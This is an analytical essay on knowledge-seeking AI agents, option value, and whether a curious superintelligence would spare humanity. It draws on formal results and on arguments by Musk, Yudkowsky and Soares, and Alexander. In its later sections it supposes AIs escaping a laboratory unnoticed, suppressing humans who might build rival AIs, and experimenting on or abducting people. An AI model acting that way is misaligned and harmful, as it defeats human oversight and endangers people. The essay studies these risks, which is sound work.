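An agent that is free to intervene can expect to learn at least as much as one that can only watch, because it could always choose to watch. Unlike Good's theorem, this result doesn't depend on the assumption that looking leaves the world unchanged. If an experiment would ruin the agent's chances of learning something later, G already includes that loss.

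This doesn't prove that the agent will intervene, since the two sides can be equal. They are equal if the agent could learn everything it wants to know by watching alone, or if all its hypotheses make the same predictions about the effects of its interventions. But watching throughout is optimal only if no other plan does better over the whole horizon, including plans that begin with watching and then switch to something else.

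Suppose the agent has seven steps in which to learn what the pond lacks, and fertilising the pond would make further study impossible. Watching for all seven steps would provide about 0.56 bits, slightly more than the 0.53 bits from fertilising it immediately. However, the agent's best plan is to watch for six steps and fertilise the pond on the last one, so in this case the threat to later learning only delays the experiment. On the last step, there is no later learning to lose, and Blackwell's result guarantees that the experiment is at least as informative as one more step of watching.

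### When an agent would stop asking

Good's theorem also shows that if an agent wants knowledge only as a means, more evidence is worth nothing to it once no possible result could change what it does. It may stop earlier if gathering more evidence takes too much effort. The agent that watches until one answer is ahead by two still has about a 16% chance of being wrong when it stops, but it expects another look to take more effort than it is worth.

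This calculation needs a reasonably good model of what the agent might find. In *Value of Information*, on the forum LessWrong, a graduate student in operations research points out that decision analysis usually assumes a complete and unbiased model. When choosing a career, for example, finding the options may be harder than picking one. You can't predict the results of your research very well before you have done any, so calculating the value of information is more useful for deciding when to stop researching.

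### Would a capable agent want to be curious?

In *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, part of the online material for their book about superintelligence, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree that almost any capable agent would investigate things it didn't understand. But they think it could do this by estimating the value of information, without enjoying discovery or wanting it for its own sake. They therefore reject the argument, which people sometimes make, that sufficiently intelligent AIs would all end up curious because an AI that took no interest in the unknown would miss things it needed to know.

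Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. It could predict that if it gave itself a love of discovery, it would be glad afterwards. But it would then spend some of its resources on discoveries that didn't help it make cubes. Fewer cubes is a bad result by its present standards, so it wouldn't make the change. They compare the change to taking a drug that makes you love opening car doors. You already open them when you need to get into a car, and the drug might only distract you from going anywhere.

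One objection is that the value of information is often hard to estimate. Yudkowsky and Soares consider someone who notices an odd-looking patch of dirt, digs out of curiosity with no particular reason to think it matters, and finds buried treasure. An agent that investigated things only when it could see the benefit would not have found it.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent could learn from such cases that information is sometimes useful for reasons nobody foresaw. It could then adopt a policy of always investigating strange squawking noises in the bathroom, and of investigating odd patches of dirt when that takes little effort, and improve the policy as it saw what worked. They also don't think human curiosity is a very good guide, since students often find the real explanation of lightning duller than stories about Thor.

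Suppose an agent loses 1 point each time it digs and gains 1,000 when it finds treasure. It thinks there is a 10% chance that one odd patch in 500 hides treasure, and a 90% chance that none do. The expected return from a single dig is 0.2 points, less than the point it loses by digging, so if the agent will see just one odd patch, it shouldn't dig. But if it will pass a million of them, it should try up to 2,000 before giving up. If there is treasure to be found, the agent has a 98% chance of finding some by then, and every later dig will gain it an average of 1 point overall. This plan gains more than 95,000 points on average, even though the agent will usually dig 2,000 holes and find nothing. An agent that looks far enough ahead can therefore behave as if it were curious without having any drive to explore.

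The calculation fails if the agent's prior is badly wrong. If the agent gave the treasure a one-in-a-million chance instead of 10%, searching would look like a waste of points, so it would never dig and never discover its mistake, like the reward-seeker that never pressed a switch because it wrongly feared a shock. A standing drive to explore would protect the agent, because the drive doesn't depend on accurate estimates. A designer who doesn't trust an agent's model of the world therefore has good reason to build in some curiosity, and the same reasoning may help explain why animals evolved it.

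The objection isn't such a good reason for the agent to want curiosity as a final goal. If the agent suspects that its estimates are unreliable, it can set aside some time to explore as insurance. If it doesn't suspect this, it won't see any need for the drive. So the objection supports a policy of exploring more than the agent's best estimates justify, which Yudkowsky and Soares already accept. An agent with this policy would behave like one that loved discovery until exploring no longer seemed worthwhile, and then it would stop.

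Yudkowsky and Soares are less convincing when they suggest that an AI that started out with a basic drive to be curious might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. The titanium cube argument seems to imply the opposite. An AI that valued discovery for its own sake would expect to make fewer discoveries after removing that goal, and would count this as a loss. It would have a reason to remove its curiosity only if it saw the drive as an inefficient way to get something else. Yudkowsky and Soares call a purely instrumental calculation the most likely result but not a guaranteed one, and say that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about what to investigate.

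If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that most capable AIs would seek knowledge only as a means to other goals, those AIs would eventually stop exploring, but they might explore an enormous amount first. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and can't calculate the best recipe in advance. If it had a billion galaxies, it might spend a million years using up one of them to try every plausible kind. Once further improvements became too small to matter, it would turn the other galaxies into its favourite cheesecake.

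## When finding out destroys the thing studied

The agent that fertilised its pond only on the last step waited so that it could learn more first. In the 1970s, economists worked out a similar argument for delay to help governments decide whether to develop wild land.

### Keeping a choice open

Arrow and Fisher (1974) argued in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* that people should be slower to make irreversible changes to a natural area if they are unsure what it will be worth. The French economist Claude Henry made a similar argument the same year. The OECD calls this benefit of waiting "quasi-option value", the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible action.

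Suppose a council can drain a pond to make farmland worth 3 points a year, and it considers only the value from this year and next. If left alone, the pond is worth 2 points this year. Next year it will be worth 7 points if a rare newt has settled there and 0 if not, with equal probability.

| Plan | This year | Next year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drain the pond now | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Keep it without finding out about the newt | 2 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
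| Keep it, find out, then decide | 2 | 5 | 7 |

In the last plan, the council keeps the pond if the newt is there and drains it if not, so next year is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5 points. Being able to find out adds 1.5 points to the value of keeping the pond, which is enough to change the decision. This gain is the quasi-option value. Hanemann (1989) points out in *Information and the concept of option value* that it differs from the value of information for the whole decision, which is only 1 point here because a council that couldn't find out would drain the pond and get 6 points.

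This argument applies only when there is uncertainty, an irreversible choice and a chance to learn more. If the council could refill the pond and bring back the newts, or had no way of finding out about them, it would gain nothing by waiting. Even when all three conditions hold, waiting can be worse. If the farmland were worth 5 points a year, draining the pond now would bring 10 points and waiting only 8.

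The same reasoning applies outside conservation. A company may do well to delay building a factory it could never sell. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the conservation and investment arguments are related.

### Watching first and dissecting last

A knowledge-seeking agent faces a similar choice to the council's, but counts bits instead of points.

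Suppose such an agent learns 0.1 bits per step by watching a pond. It could also drain the pond, sieve the mud and sequence every microbe. For simplicity, assume this dissection takes one step, teaches the agent 2 bits and leaves nothing to watch. Dissection and watching teach different things, so the agent can add the two amounts.

If the agent has 100 steps and values all information equally, its best plan is to watch the pond for 99 steps and dissect it on the last one, which yields 9.9 + 2 = 11.9 bits. Watching throughout would yield 10 bits, and dissecting the pond immediately would yield 2. For any fixed horizon, the best plan is still to dissect the pond on the last step, because the agent then has no later steps in which to watch it.

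Now suppose the agent has no fixed last step and discounts later results instead. Let g be its discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which it multiplies the value of information for each step of delay. Dissecting now is worth 2 bits, while watching once and then dissecting is worth 0.1 + 2g. The agent therefore dissects the pond at once if

0.1 < 2(1 − g),

which means if g is below 0.95. If g is above 0.95, another look is always worth the delay, so the agent watches forever. With g = 0.99, for example, watching forever is worth 0.1 / (1 − 0.99) = 10 bits. With g = 0.9 it is worth only 1 bit, and the agent dissects the pond.

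Like impatience, a threat to a system or to the agent's access to it can make the agent destroy the system sooner. Suppose the agent doesn't discount at all, but after each step there is a chance that the pond will dry up or that somebody will take the agent's tools away. If that chance is above 5%, the agent will dissect the pond immediately.

An agent may also spare the pond because of how it plans. If it looks six steps ahead, as the agents in the maze did, it will plan to watch for five steps and dissect on the sixth. But after one step it makes a new plan, which again puts the dissection on the sixth step. It keeps postponing the dissection as long as it learns enough by watching.

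These results depend on the assumption that watching and dissection teach different things. If dissection revealed everything that watching could, the agent would gain nothing by watching first.

### Why watching pays less and less

The patient agent watches forever only because each look provides as much information as the last. That can't continue if the agent's initial uncertainty is finite. Information gain is a reduction in entropy, and entropy can't go below zero, so the expected total gain can't exceed the entropy of the prior. If the prior has 10 bits of entropy and dissection would account for 2 of them, watching can provide at most 8, which is enough for 80 steps at 0.1 bits each.

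More realistically, the agent might learn 2% less from each look than from the one before. Watching forever would then yield 5 bits in total. An agent with g = 0.99 dissects the pond once a look yields less than 2(1 − g) = 0.02 bits, which happens after 80 looks. An agent with g = 0.999 discounts the future only a tenth as much, but it dissects the pond after 194 looks, just 114 later.

The decline can be uneven. An agent that is 99% sure which of two hypotheses is true has only 0.08 bits of uncertainty left, but a surprising observation could return it to 50/50, which is a full bit of uncertainty. Leike notes that there is no limit on how much the expected information gain can change in a single step. A system that seemed boring can therefore become interesting again, as long as it hasn't been destroyed. But the agent's estimate of what it will learn by watching already includes such surprises,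 so they don't raise the limit on the total.

The limit disappears if the prior has infinite entropy, which is possible even though its probabilities add up to one. For example, a prior could sort hypotheses into numbered groups, starting from k = 1, where group k contains 2ᵏ equally likely hypotheses and has a total probability of 1 / (k(k + 1)). Finding the right hypothesis within group k takes k bits, so that group adds at least 1 / (k + 1) bits to the entropy. The total entropy is therefore at least ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit.

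This problem affects the priors that theorists use for ideal agents. In a forum post, *Infinite entropy of universal prior and its implications for our universe*, Leuenberger (2025) cites a standard textbook for the fact that the universal prior has infinite entropy. *Entropy Measures vs. Algorithmic Information* (2009) proves the same for a version that limits how long each program may run.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) avoids the problem by using a prior with finite entropy. The prior is proportional to 2^(−K(1+ε)), where K is again the length of the shortest program and ε is a small positive number. If ε is 0.1, the ε term divides the weight of a 100-bit hypothesis by about a thousand.

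Even a prior with infinite entropy wouldn't guarantee that the pond stays interesting to the agent. As in the delusion box example, an ideal predictor makes only a limited amount of error in whichever world it is in, so the agent might keep expecting to learn a lot in a world where it can learn only a finite amount. Its remaining uncertainty could also be about something other than the pond.

### When the pond keeps changing

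So far, the agent has wanted to know the laws that govern the pond. An agent that wants to know the pond's current state has a more lasting reason to watch.

Suppose the wind has a 10% chance each night of blowing the algae to the opposite side of the pond, and the agent knows this. Each morning, the agent gains about 0.47 bits by looking to see which side they are on. It can learn this much every day because the wind creates new uncertainty every night. If dissection still yields 2 bits, the agent will dissect the pond only if g is below about 0.77, so even a fairly impatient agent would watch forever.

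KL-KSA ignores noise, so it would gain nothing from those mornings. It would also gain nothing from any other chance event whose probability it knows, such as a rare mutation or an unusual path taken by a flock of birds. People might value a living system for its particular history, but an agent that wants to learn only the laws would have no use for that history once it no longer helped to reveal them.

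Wanting to know the current state of a pond doesn't reliably keep an agent from disturbing it either, because the agent could learn just as much from something else that changes at random. When Aslanides put a tile that produced random observations into a maze, two entropy-seeking agents stopped exploring and watched it.

### Copies and simulations

Rarity protects a system from this kind of agent, because having a spare removes the agent's reason to wait. With two identical ponds, the patient agent with g = 0.99 can dissect one immediately and watch the other forever. If each look is worth 0.1 bits, this plan is worth 2 + 0.99 × 10 = 11.9 bits, compared with 10 for watching alone.

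One dissection is enough only if it gives a clear answer. In the room with the two linked switches, a single trial gave about 0.07 bits, and it took a hundred trials to learn more than 0.99 bits. If every trial had destroyed a pair of switches, the agent could have used up a hundred pairs to answer one question.

Having something unique to teach would not protect a system, because it would also make the system worth dissecting. If there are 100 ponds with nothing in common and the agent can study only one per step, it could learn 200 bits in 100 steps by dissecting them all, or 10 bits by watching one. A pond would be safer if it were the only interesting thing to study.

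The agent may also be able to destroy only part of a system. Hanemann notes that some conclusions about option value change if development can be partial instead of all or nothing. For the council, draining one corner of the pond might be the quickest way to find out what lives there. Leaving the whole pond untouched would then no longer be the plan that preserved the council's ability to learn.

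*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) lists simulated exploration among the existing approaches to safety, with self-driving cars as an example. A car can crash in a simulator without hurting anyone, and an agent could likewise try out fertilisers on a simulated pond. But a simulation can only show what follows from the information put into it. If nobody knows how the pond's microbes respond to a new chemical, the simulated result will be a guess.

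Once a simulation is good enough, the agent no longer needs the original. Worse, it might have to take the pond apart to make an accurate copy. If it could then learn 0.1 bits per step from the copy, as it did from the pond, it would gain 2 bits from the dissection and lose only one observation, so it would dissect the pond at once, however patient it was. The copy would need to reproduce only what the agent wanted to know, so it could leave out everything else people valued about the pond.

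### Agents that have to try everything

The patient knowledge-seeker has a reason to postpone destructive experiments, but some reward-seeking agents must eventually run them, because their designers require the agents to perform well in every possible world.

The requirement is asymptotic optimality. The value of a policy is the average reward it can expect from now on, with less weight on later rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V* be the value of the best policy available from the agent's present situation, and V the value of its own policy. The agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

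V* − V → 0 with probability 1.

Weak asymptotic optimality, which BayesExp achieves, concerns only the average gap. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with two levers, one that pays out two thirds of the time and one that pays out a third of the time. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling the better lever must approach 100%. A weakly optimal agent can still have occasional periods of pulling the worse lever, provided they take up a shrinking share of its time.

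Cohen and colleagues proved that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation in which some fixed plan would have at least a certain chance of causing the event within a set number of steps. The theorem also assumes that the true environment doesn't offer nearly perfect rewards forever, which they call the "No Heaven" assumption.

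The title of their paper refers to the case where the event is the agent's own destruction. Either the agent gets destroyed or it permanently loses any real opportunity to destroy itself, which they call being incapacitated. They compare this to a mental hospital, where even a pen gives people the ability to harm themselves. The theorem covers any event, so it also applies to the destruction of whatever the agent is studying.

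Suppose a boat can open a sluice gate that might drain the pond. Imagine a world exactly like the real one, except that opening the gate for the seventh time brings perfect rewards forever. If the boat opens the gate six times and then never again, it will see the same things in both worlds, but in the imagined one it will miss those rewards, so its performance will never approach the best available. The boat must do well in every computable world, including this one, so it has to open the gate a seventh time. The same argument applies to the eighth time and every later one.

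If the gate usually sticks, so that each attempt has only a 1% chance of draining the pond, the pond has a 37% chance of surviving 100 attempts and a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. Apart from luck, the pond survives only if the boat loses access to the gate, for example because someone locks it.

Cohen and colleagues proved a slightly weaker result for weakly optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being regularly accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

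The boat doesn't have to think the imagined world is likely. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think so and wasn't going to try, but it bothered him that he could never be sure what he was missing. An asymptotically optimal agent can't leave such a question unanswered.

Sublinear regret, a stricter standard, compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning, so early losses count against the agent. But Leike explains that no agent can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment, because it may fall into a trap and never recover. Asymptotic optimality is achievable partly because it disregards damage the agent has already done.

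### Agents that are allowed to stop

AIXI, the ideal reward-seeker, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. It averages over the worlds it considers possible, so exploring for a very unlikely benefit may not be worth the risk.

Cohen and colleagues give a simplified example with two buttons. The safe button always gives half a point. The other gives nothing at first, but at some unknown time it may start to give a full point on every press. The agent assigns a 50% probability to this never happening and 25% to its having already happened. It multiplies the value of each reward by 0.9 for every step of delay.

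If the agent tries the unknown button on its first turn and then returns to the safe one if it gets nothing, its expected value is

0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875.

This is better than the 0.5 the agent would get by always pressing the safe button. But if it tries the unknown button at step 100 and still gets nothing, the probability that the button will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Another try is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent should stop trying it. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to keep trying, in case the button started giving rewards at step 1,000 or step 1,000,000.

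A designer could also keep an AI from interfering by giving it a false fear, like the one that kept the earlier reward-seeker from pressing its switch. Leike describes a "dogmatic prior", which assigns high probability to worlds where deviating from some computable policy means zero reward forever. AIXI then follows that policy as long as its expected reward doesn't get too close to zero. In principle, such a prior could make AIXI watch a pond and never touch it. The method would fail for an asymptotically optimal agent, which has to test whether deviating really ends its reward.

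In the forum discussion *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a commenter concludes that even weak optimality is too strong a requirement. The commenter looks for a weaker guarantee that would still be useful, but finds it hard to avoid ending up with expected utility maximisation, which means choosing the action with the best average result over the worlds the agent considers possible. The agent could then leave the sluice gate alone, but only if its prior and goals made this the better choice.

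### Inq

Cohen and colleagues had already designed an agent that is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance. They named it the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. It usually takes the action that it expects to bring the most reward, but it sometimes takes a step of an "expedition", a plan for learning as much as possible in a set number of steps. The probability of taking a step of a particular expedition of length m is

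min{1 / (m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain},

where η (the Greek letter eta) is a constant that controls how readily Inq explores. The first term keeps the probabilities from adding up to more than one. The second makes Inq more likely to explore when it has more to learn. Inq makes a new random choice at every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it chooses that expedition ten times.

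The proof requires that Inq not become more farsighted over time. It also uses a prior with finite entropy, so Inq has only a finite amount to learn and its probability of exploring shrinks to zero. But Inq never stops exploring completely. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t. It explores about 7 times in its first 1,000 steps and about 7 more times in the next 999,000, so someone watching during a long gap might think it had stopped experimenting with the sluice gate.

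Experiments in simulated mazes compared Inq with BayesExp, the reward-seeker that sometimes explores like KL-KSA, and with an agent that uses Thompson sampling. The Thompson sampling agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. All three did about equally well in a 10-by-10 maze. In a 20-by-20 maze, Inq and BayesExp did better than Thompson sampling, probably because they always had a reason to visit new tiles. Like the earlier maze experiments, these tests provide little evidence about the danger of irreversible experiments.

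The dissection example shows how dangerous Inq could be. For a one-step expedition, Inq considers only what it can learn in that step, which is 0.1 bits from watching or 2 bits from dissection. With η = 1, the value that Cohen and colleagues used in their tests, Inq has a 50% chance of dissecting the pond on its first step. Its longer expeditions would put the dissection last, but the probability of taking each step of a ten-step expedition is at most 1 in 1,100. Inq also ignores rewards when it decides whether to explore, so it could destroy a pond that was its only source of reward.

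### Traps the agent doesn't see

Orseau and colleagues found that KL-KSA avoids inescapable traps, while Cohen and colleagues say that Inq and BayesExp, which explore in a similar way, end up destroyed or incapacitated. One reason for the difference is how far ahead the agents plan when they explore. KL-KSA can take into account everything a trap would prevent it from learning over its lifetime. Inq and BayesExp plan each period of exploration separately, so a trap at the end of a period doesn't reduce the information they expect to gain during it.

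The proof about trying everything doesn't carry over to KL-KSA if its prior has finite entropy, because it then can't expect endless information from any world it imagines. It can abandon an experiment once it has nothing more to learn from it. But a single attempt may kill everything in a pond, and KL-KSA avoids only the traps it foresees. If it explores 1,000 unfamiliar places and each has a 0.1% chance of being an unrecognised trap, it has a 37% chance of avoiding every trap.

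Cohen and colleagues think the usual assumption that agents can recover from every mistake may have misled researchers about safe exploration, because it rules out the disasters that matter most. They propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a pilot if the task is flying. Mentee is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does. They proved that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that it hands over control less and less often.

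The mentor doesn't need to recognise every danger. A pilot might never try a complicated and fatal sequence of controls simply because it is unfamiliar, even if the pilot couldn't have identified it as fatal. Mentee therefore avoids trying such a sequence to see what happens. When Mentee isn't exploring, though, it chooses the action it expects to be most rewarding, so it would still drain the pond if it had learned enough to be confident that draining it would bring the most reward.

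## Whether a curious superintelligence would leave humanity alone

Some people expect a curious AI to protect humanity rather than experiment on it. Elon Musk said so in July 2023, when he presented his new AI company, xAI. He said the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking", because "to a superintelligence, humanity is much more interesting than not humanity" (Shin, 2023, *Elon Musk wants to create a superintelligent A.I*). A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any person. Musk thought people were probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids he could point to combined.

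Two writers on AI forums have reached the same conclusion for other reasons. One argues that no computer could simulate people well enough to replace them. The other argues that complexity like humanity's is so rare that almost any powerful AI would preserve it.

### What Musk says now

Musk gave a fuller version in an early 2026 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel and John Collison. He said xAI's mission is to understand the universe. He argued that an AI can't do this unless it exists and is curious, so it should want intelligence to spread, last longer and take more forms. In his view, it will also be curious about where humanity is going, so it should want humanity to continue.

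Patel objected that people might be less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity. He argued that getting rid of humanity would make room for only a few more robots, all much the same, and that the AI would "lose the information associated with humanity". This is a better argument than comparing people with rocks, because it requires only that people be more interesting than a few more similar robots, not that they be the most interesting thing in the universe.

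Musk wasn't certain that this would work. He told Patel that "these things are only probabilities", and that he didn't expect people to control something vastly more intelligent than they are. When Patel pointed out that people study the universe without helping chimpanzees to spread, Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them instead. He thought that Grok, xAI's model, would go further and want human civilisation to expand.

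In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that Musk is not very concerned about whether people survive, provided the AIs are conscious and intelligent. Musk called himself "very pro-human" in the interview. Mowshowitz also writes that xAI's former safety team has left.

xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. Condon and O'Brien (2026), in *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’*, reported the merger in February. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Has Changed His Mission Statement* quotes Musk's description of SpaceX's mission, which is to "extend consciousness and life as we know it to the stars". That doesn't mention curiosity, but Musk hasn't dropped the idea. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that the most important principle for making AI safe is to have it seek the truth and be deeply curious about everything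 in the universe. The editors of Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of the interview, summarise the hope as an AI that sees human civilisation as a valuable sample of evolution. They also say it would treat people like chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk says ‘people will find ways to be happy’* reports that when the conversation turned to people no longer being in charge, Musk joked, "I hope AI is nice to us."

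In December Musk gave a different reason for keeping people. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Fears Losing Kids and His Mind Most* (2026), he argued that people are resilient and could serve as a safeguard if digital intelligence proved fragile. In Huxiu's translation of that interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggests that AI could aim to maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole. An AI with that goal would have a direct reason to leave people free. The argument from curiosity is meant to reach the same result without giving the AI that goal.

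### Why an AI might need real people

A curious AI could dispense with people if it had a good enough copy of them. The forum post *AI Needs Us?* argues that it will never have one, because a map is always simpler than the place it represents. The post uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. If the shortest complete description of your life is as long as your life, the AI can't replace you with a formula. The post also cites Stephen Wolfram's idea that some processes are computationally irreducible, meaning you can find out what they will do only by running them step by step.

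Chaos adds to the difficulty. The physicist Michael Berry gave the example of predicting a billiard ball's path. By the ninth collision, the prediction has to include the gravity of a person standing next to the table, and by the 56th, every elementary particle in the universe.

*AI Needs Us?* accepts that a rough model of society would be good enough for routine purposes, but argues that a small invention or cultural change missing from the model could ruin its forecasts. Rare events are often the ones that matter. A simulation detailed enough to include such events might contain conscious people, and turning it off would kill them. This last point comes from Iain M. Banks's novels, and it would deter only an AI that cared whether simulated people died.

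*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation*, another forum post, makes a broader claim that also covers AIs that don't value knowledge for its own sake. Its author treats intelligence as the ability to compress the world into patterns. Better patterns help with any goal, so any AI should want to find more of them. The author says an AI can't get new patterns from its own simulations, because those only work out the implications of what it already knows. It needs complexity from outside, and Earth has the largest known supply.

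Suppose an AI wants only to make paperclips. It might one day meet a rival from another part of the universe that wants only to make screwdrivers, and something it had learned from human civilisation might help it win. The AI would try to avoid destroying humanity or interfering with people, because either would spoil its training data. The author imagines it escaping from a laboratory, spreading through space and leaving an observer behind, perhaps without anyone on Earth ever knowing. As evidence, the author notes that people protect isolated islanders and sterilise Mars probes, and seem to do more of this as they become more powerful.

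### What the arguments assume

For these arguments to show that a curious AI would leave people alone, four things have to be true:

- The AI values knowledge for its own sake, or always needs more of it.
- People never run out of things to teach it.
- It can't learn more by using the same matter, energy and time for something else.
- It learns most from people if it leaves them free.

People might survive even if the last of these were false, but they wouldn't be left alone.

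### Would it want knowledge?

Yudkowsky and Soares expect most capable AIs to seek knowledge only as a means to something else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, so we can't assume that a superintelligence would share scientists' curiosity. But he expects most agents to find many kinds of information useful.

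The problem for the paperclip argument is that keeping humanity also puts the AI at risk. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that something the AI learns from people will decide a contest with a distant rival, and a one-in-a-thousand chance that people, if left free, will build a rival on Earth. If losing to either rival would be equally bad, the AI should stop people from building one. *Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* deals with this by ranking survival above complexity and assuming that people are not a threat, but people who have built one superintelligence can presumably build another.

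Musk's argument avoids the problem, because he wants designers to make the AI curious. The blogger Scott Alexander doubts that they could. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), he points out that designers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals would lead it to act the same way during training. An AI might explore the jungles of Guatemala and send probes to the moons of Neptune because it wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system. If it became powerful enough, it might empty the solar system, since it would then know everything about it. Another AI might be curious only about things that already exist, and might stop people from having children because new people would make the world more complicated.

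Both of Alexander's examples resemble the agent that drained a pond to make it easier to predict. A designer might avoid this behavior by defining curiosity as KL-KSA does, if anyone knew how to train that goal into a real system. Let's assume someone does know how, and the AI really is curious.

### Would people stay interesting?

Alexander thinks a curious AI would eventually get bored. Scientists have occasionally raised colonies of extremely happy rats to see what would happen. Once they knew, they went back to other experiments, such as testing how long rats would struggle before drowning.

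The theory mostly supports him. If an AI starts with finite uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount from people. That might still take a very long time, because societies keep changing and may do things the AI has never seen. But a superintelligence would presumably learn quickly, so its curiosity might not protect humanity for as long as Musk wants.

Even if human behaviour is irreducible, a curious AI could run out of things to learn from people, because what can't be compressed isn't necessarily informative. Once KL-KSA has learned the laws of human behaviour, whatever remains unpredictable may be no more use to it than rolls of a fair die. Schmidhuber's agent would get no reward from it either. People's unpredictability therefore may not give either agent a reason to preserve them, just as the chaotic motion of billiard balls gives no reason to preserve every billiard table.

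The argument works better for an AI that wants to know exactly what each person will do, not just the general laws of human behavior. Even then, the same reasoning could lead the AI to use our atoms to build computers. A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* points out that the only way to know more digits of pi is to keep computing them, so a curious AI should build ever larger computers to do this.

The author replied that an AI would prefer to study more complex things, and that people are more complex than pi. The claim about pi is right by the author's own measure, Kolmogorov complexity, because a short program can print even a billion digits of pi. But a billion random digits almost certainly have about as much Kolmogorov complexity as a billion digits can have. A record of human behaviour of the same length would have less, because people have habits. An AI that ranked things this way would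 prefer noise to people, as Alexander also warns.

The commenter's objection doesn't depend on pi being especially interesting. An endless subject still has to compete with everything else the AI could study.

### Could it learn more from something else?

In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI that loves truth would have more efficient ways to pursue it than keeping humans around. They compare it to an AI that loves symmetry. Our left and right sides match and we make a lot of car wheels, but that AI could rearrange our atoms into something more symmetrical, or build factories that make symmetrical objects more efficiently than we do. In *Won’t AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, they add that a truth-loving AI could build other minds to study, and that the most fascinating possible minds would almost never be human.

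A commenter on *AI Needs Us?* argues that a superintelligence could probably design things more interesting than people or rocks, since both existed before anyone could design things to be interesting. Alexander suggests that after studying happy people for a thousand years, an AI might find intelligent lizards more appealing.

Musk's point about variety answers this objection better than comparing Earth with Mars, which fails because the AI isn't limited to what already exists. Suppose an AI keeps repeating an experiment to measure an unknown probability. After the first few trials, it gains only about half a bit each time it doubles the total number of trials. Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. If the AI were already using all the rest to run this experiment, adding Earth's share would teach it about a third of a billionth of a bit, which is probably less than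 it would learn from talking to one person for a minute.

But the AI could run new experiments instead of repeating the same one. Patel suggested that it could make a million different kinds of robots. As long as it kept thinking of new things to try, Earth's share of the sunlight might be worth much more to it. Nobody knows how soon a superintelligence would run out of ideas.

Timing is also a problem for Musk's argument. The AI would start on Earth, where our land, factories and power stations would be a large share of everything it could reach. Once it controlled the rest of the solar system, it might have to give up almost none of its resources to spare people, but people would have to survive until then.

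### Would it have to leave people free?

If the AI found people endlessly informative and had no better use for their atoms, it would have a reason to keep them, but it might keep them as people keep laboratory animals. Whether it would leave them alone depends mostly on whether people are more informative when they are free, and the claim that they are is the weakest part of the argument.

Alexander observes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". An AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group, keep people in tanks, or dissect a few thousand and simulate the rest. He predicts that it would scan everyone, vaporise the originals and run mostly crude simulations, because it would want general principles rather than accurate copies of particular people.

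Yudkowsky and Soares compare people to chickens. Farmers have no better way of making eggs, so chickens survive in enormous numbers, but often in terrible conditions. Breeders have also given some modern chickens breasts so large that the birds can't walk. In *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, they note that the pressure to treat chickens better comes from people who care about chickens, not from people who only want cheap eggs. An AI interested in history might preserve our brains, or store a record of how our atoms used to be arranged, instead of keeping us alive.

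The chimpanzees in Musk's example have a similar history. People have protected wild chimpanzees partly because some people care about them. But curious people also experimented on chimpanzees for decades. The US National Institutes of Health didn't stop supporting invasive research on them until 2015, after a review found most of it unnecessary.

The theory gives little reason to expect a curious AI to be gentler. A knowledge-seeker that is free to intervene will limit itself to watching only if no other plan would teach it more, which seems unlikely with people. Many of the interesting questions about people are about causes, such as what makes them trust each other or start wars. Watching is an unreliable way to answer these questions because human societies are full of feedback and hidden common causes.

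The best argument that a curious AI would leave humanity alone is that interference contaminates the data. If the AI takes over the world, it can no longer see what people would have done without it. But this gives it a good reason to leave only some people alone. It could experiment on one group and compare it with an undisturbed one, as ecologists do with lakes. If it secretly abducted one person in a million, it would have about 8,000 subjects, and the rest of humanity might carry on much as before.

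*Instrumental Convergence to Complexity Preservation* compares interference to training a language model on another model's output. Such training is especially harmful when nobody can tell which text came from a model. An AI that kept a record of its own experiments could allow for their effects, although it might not be able to work out what would have happened without them.

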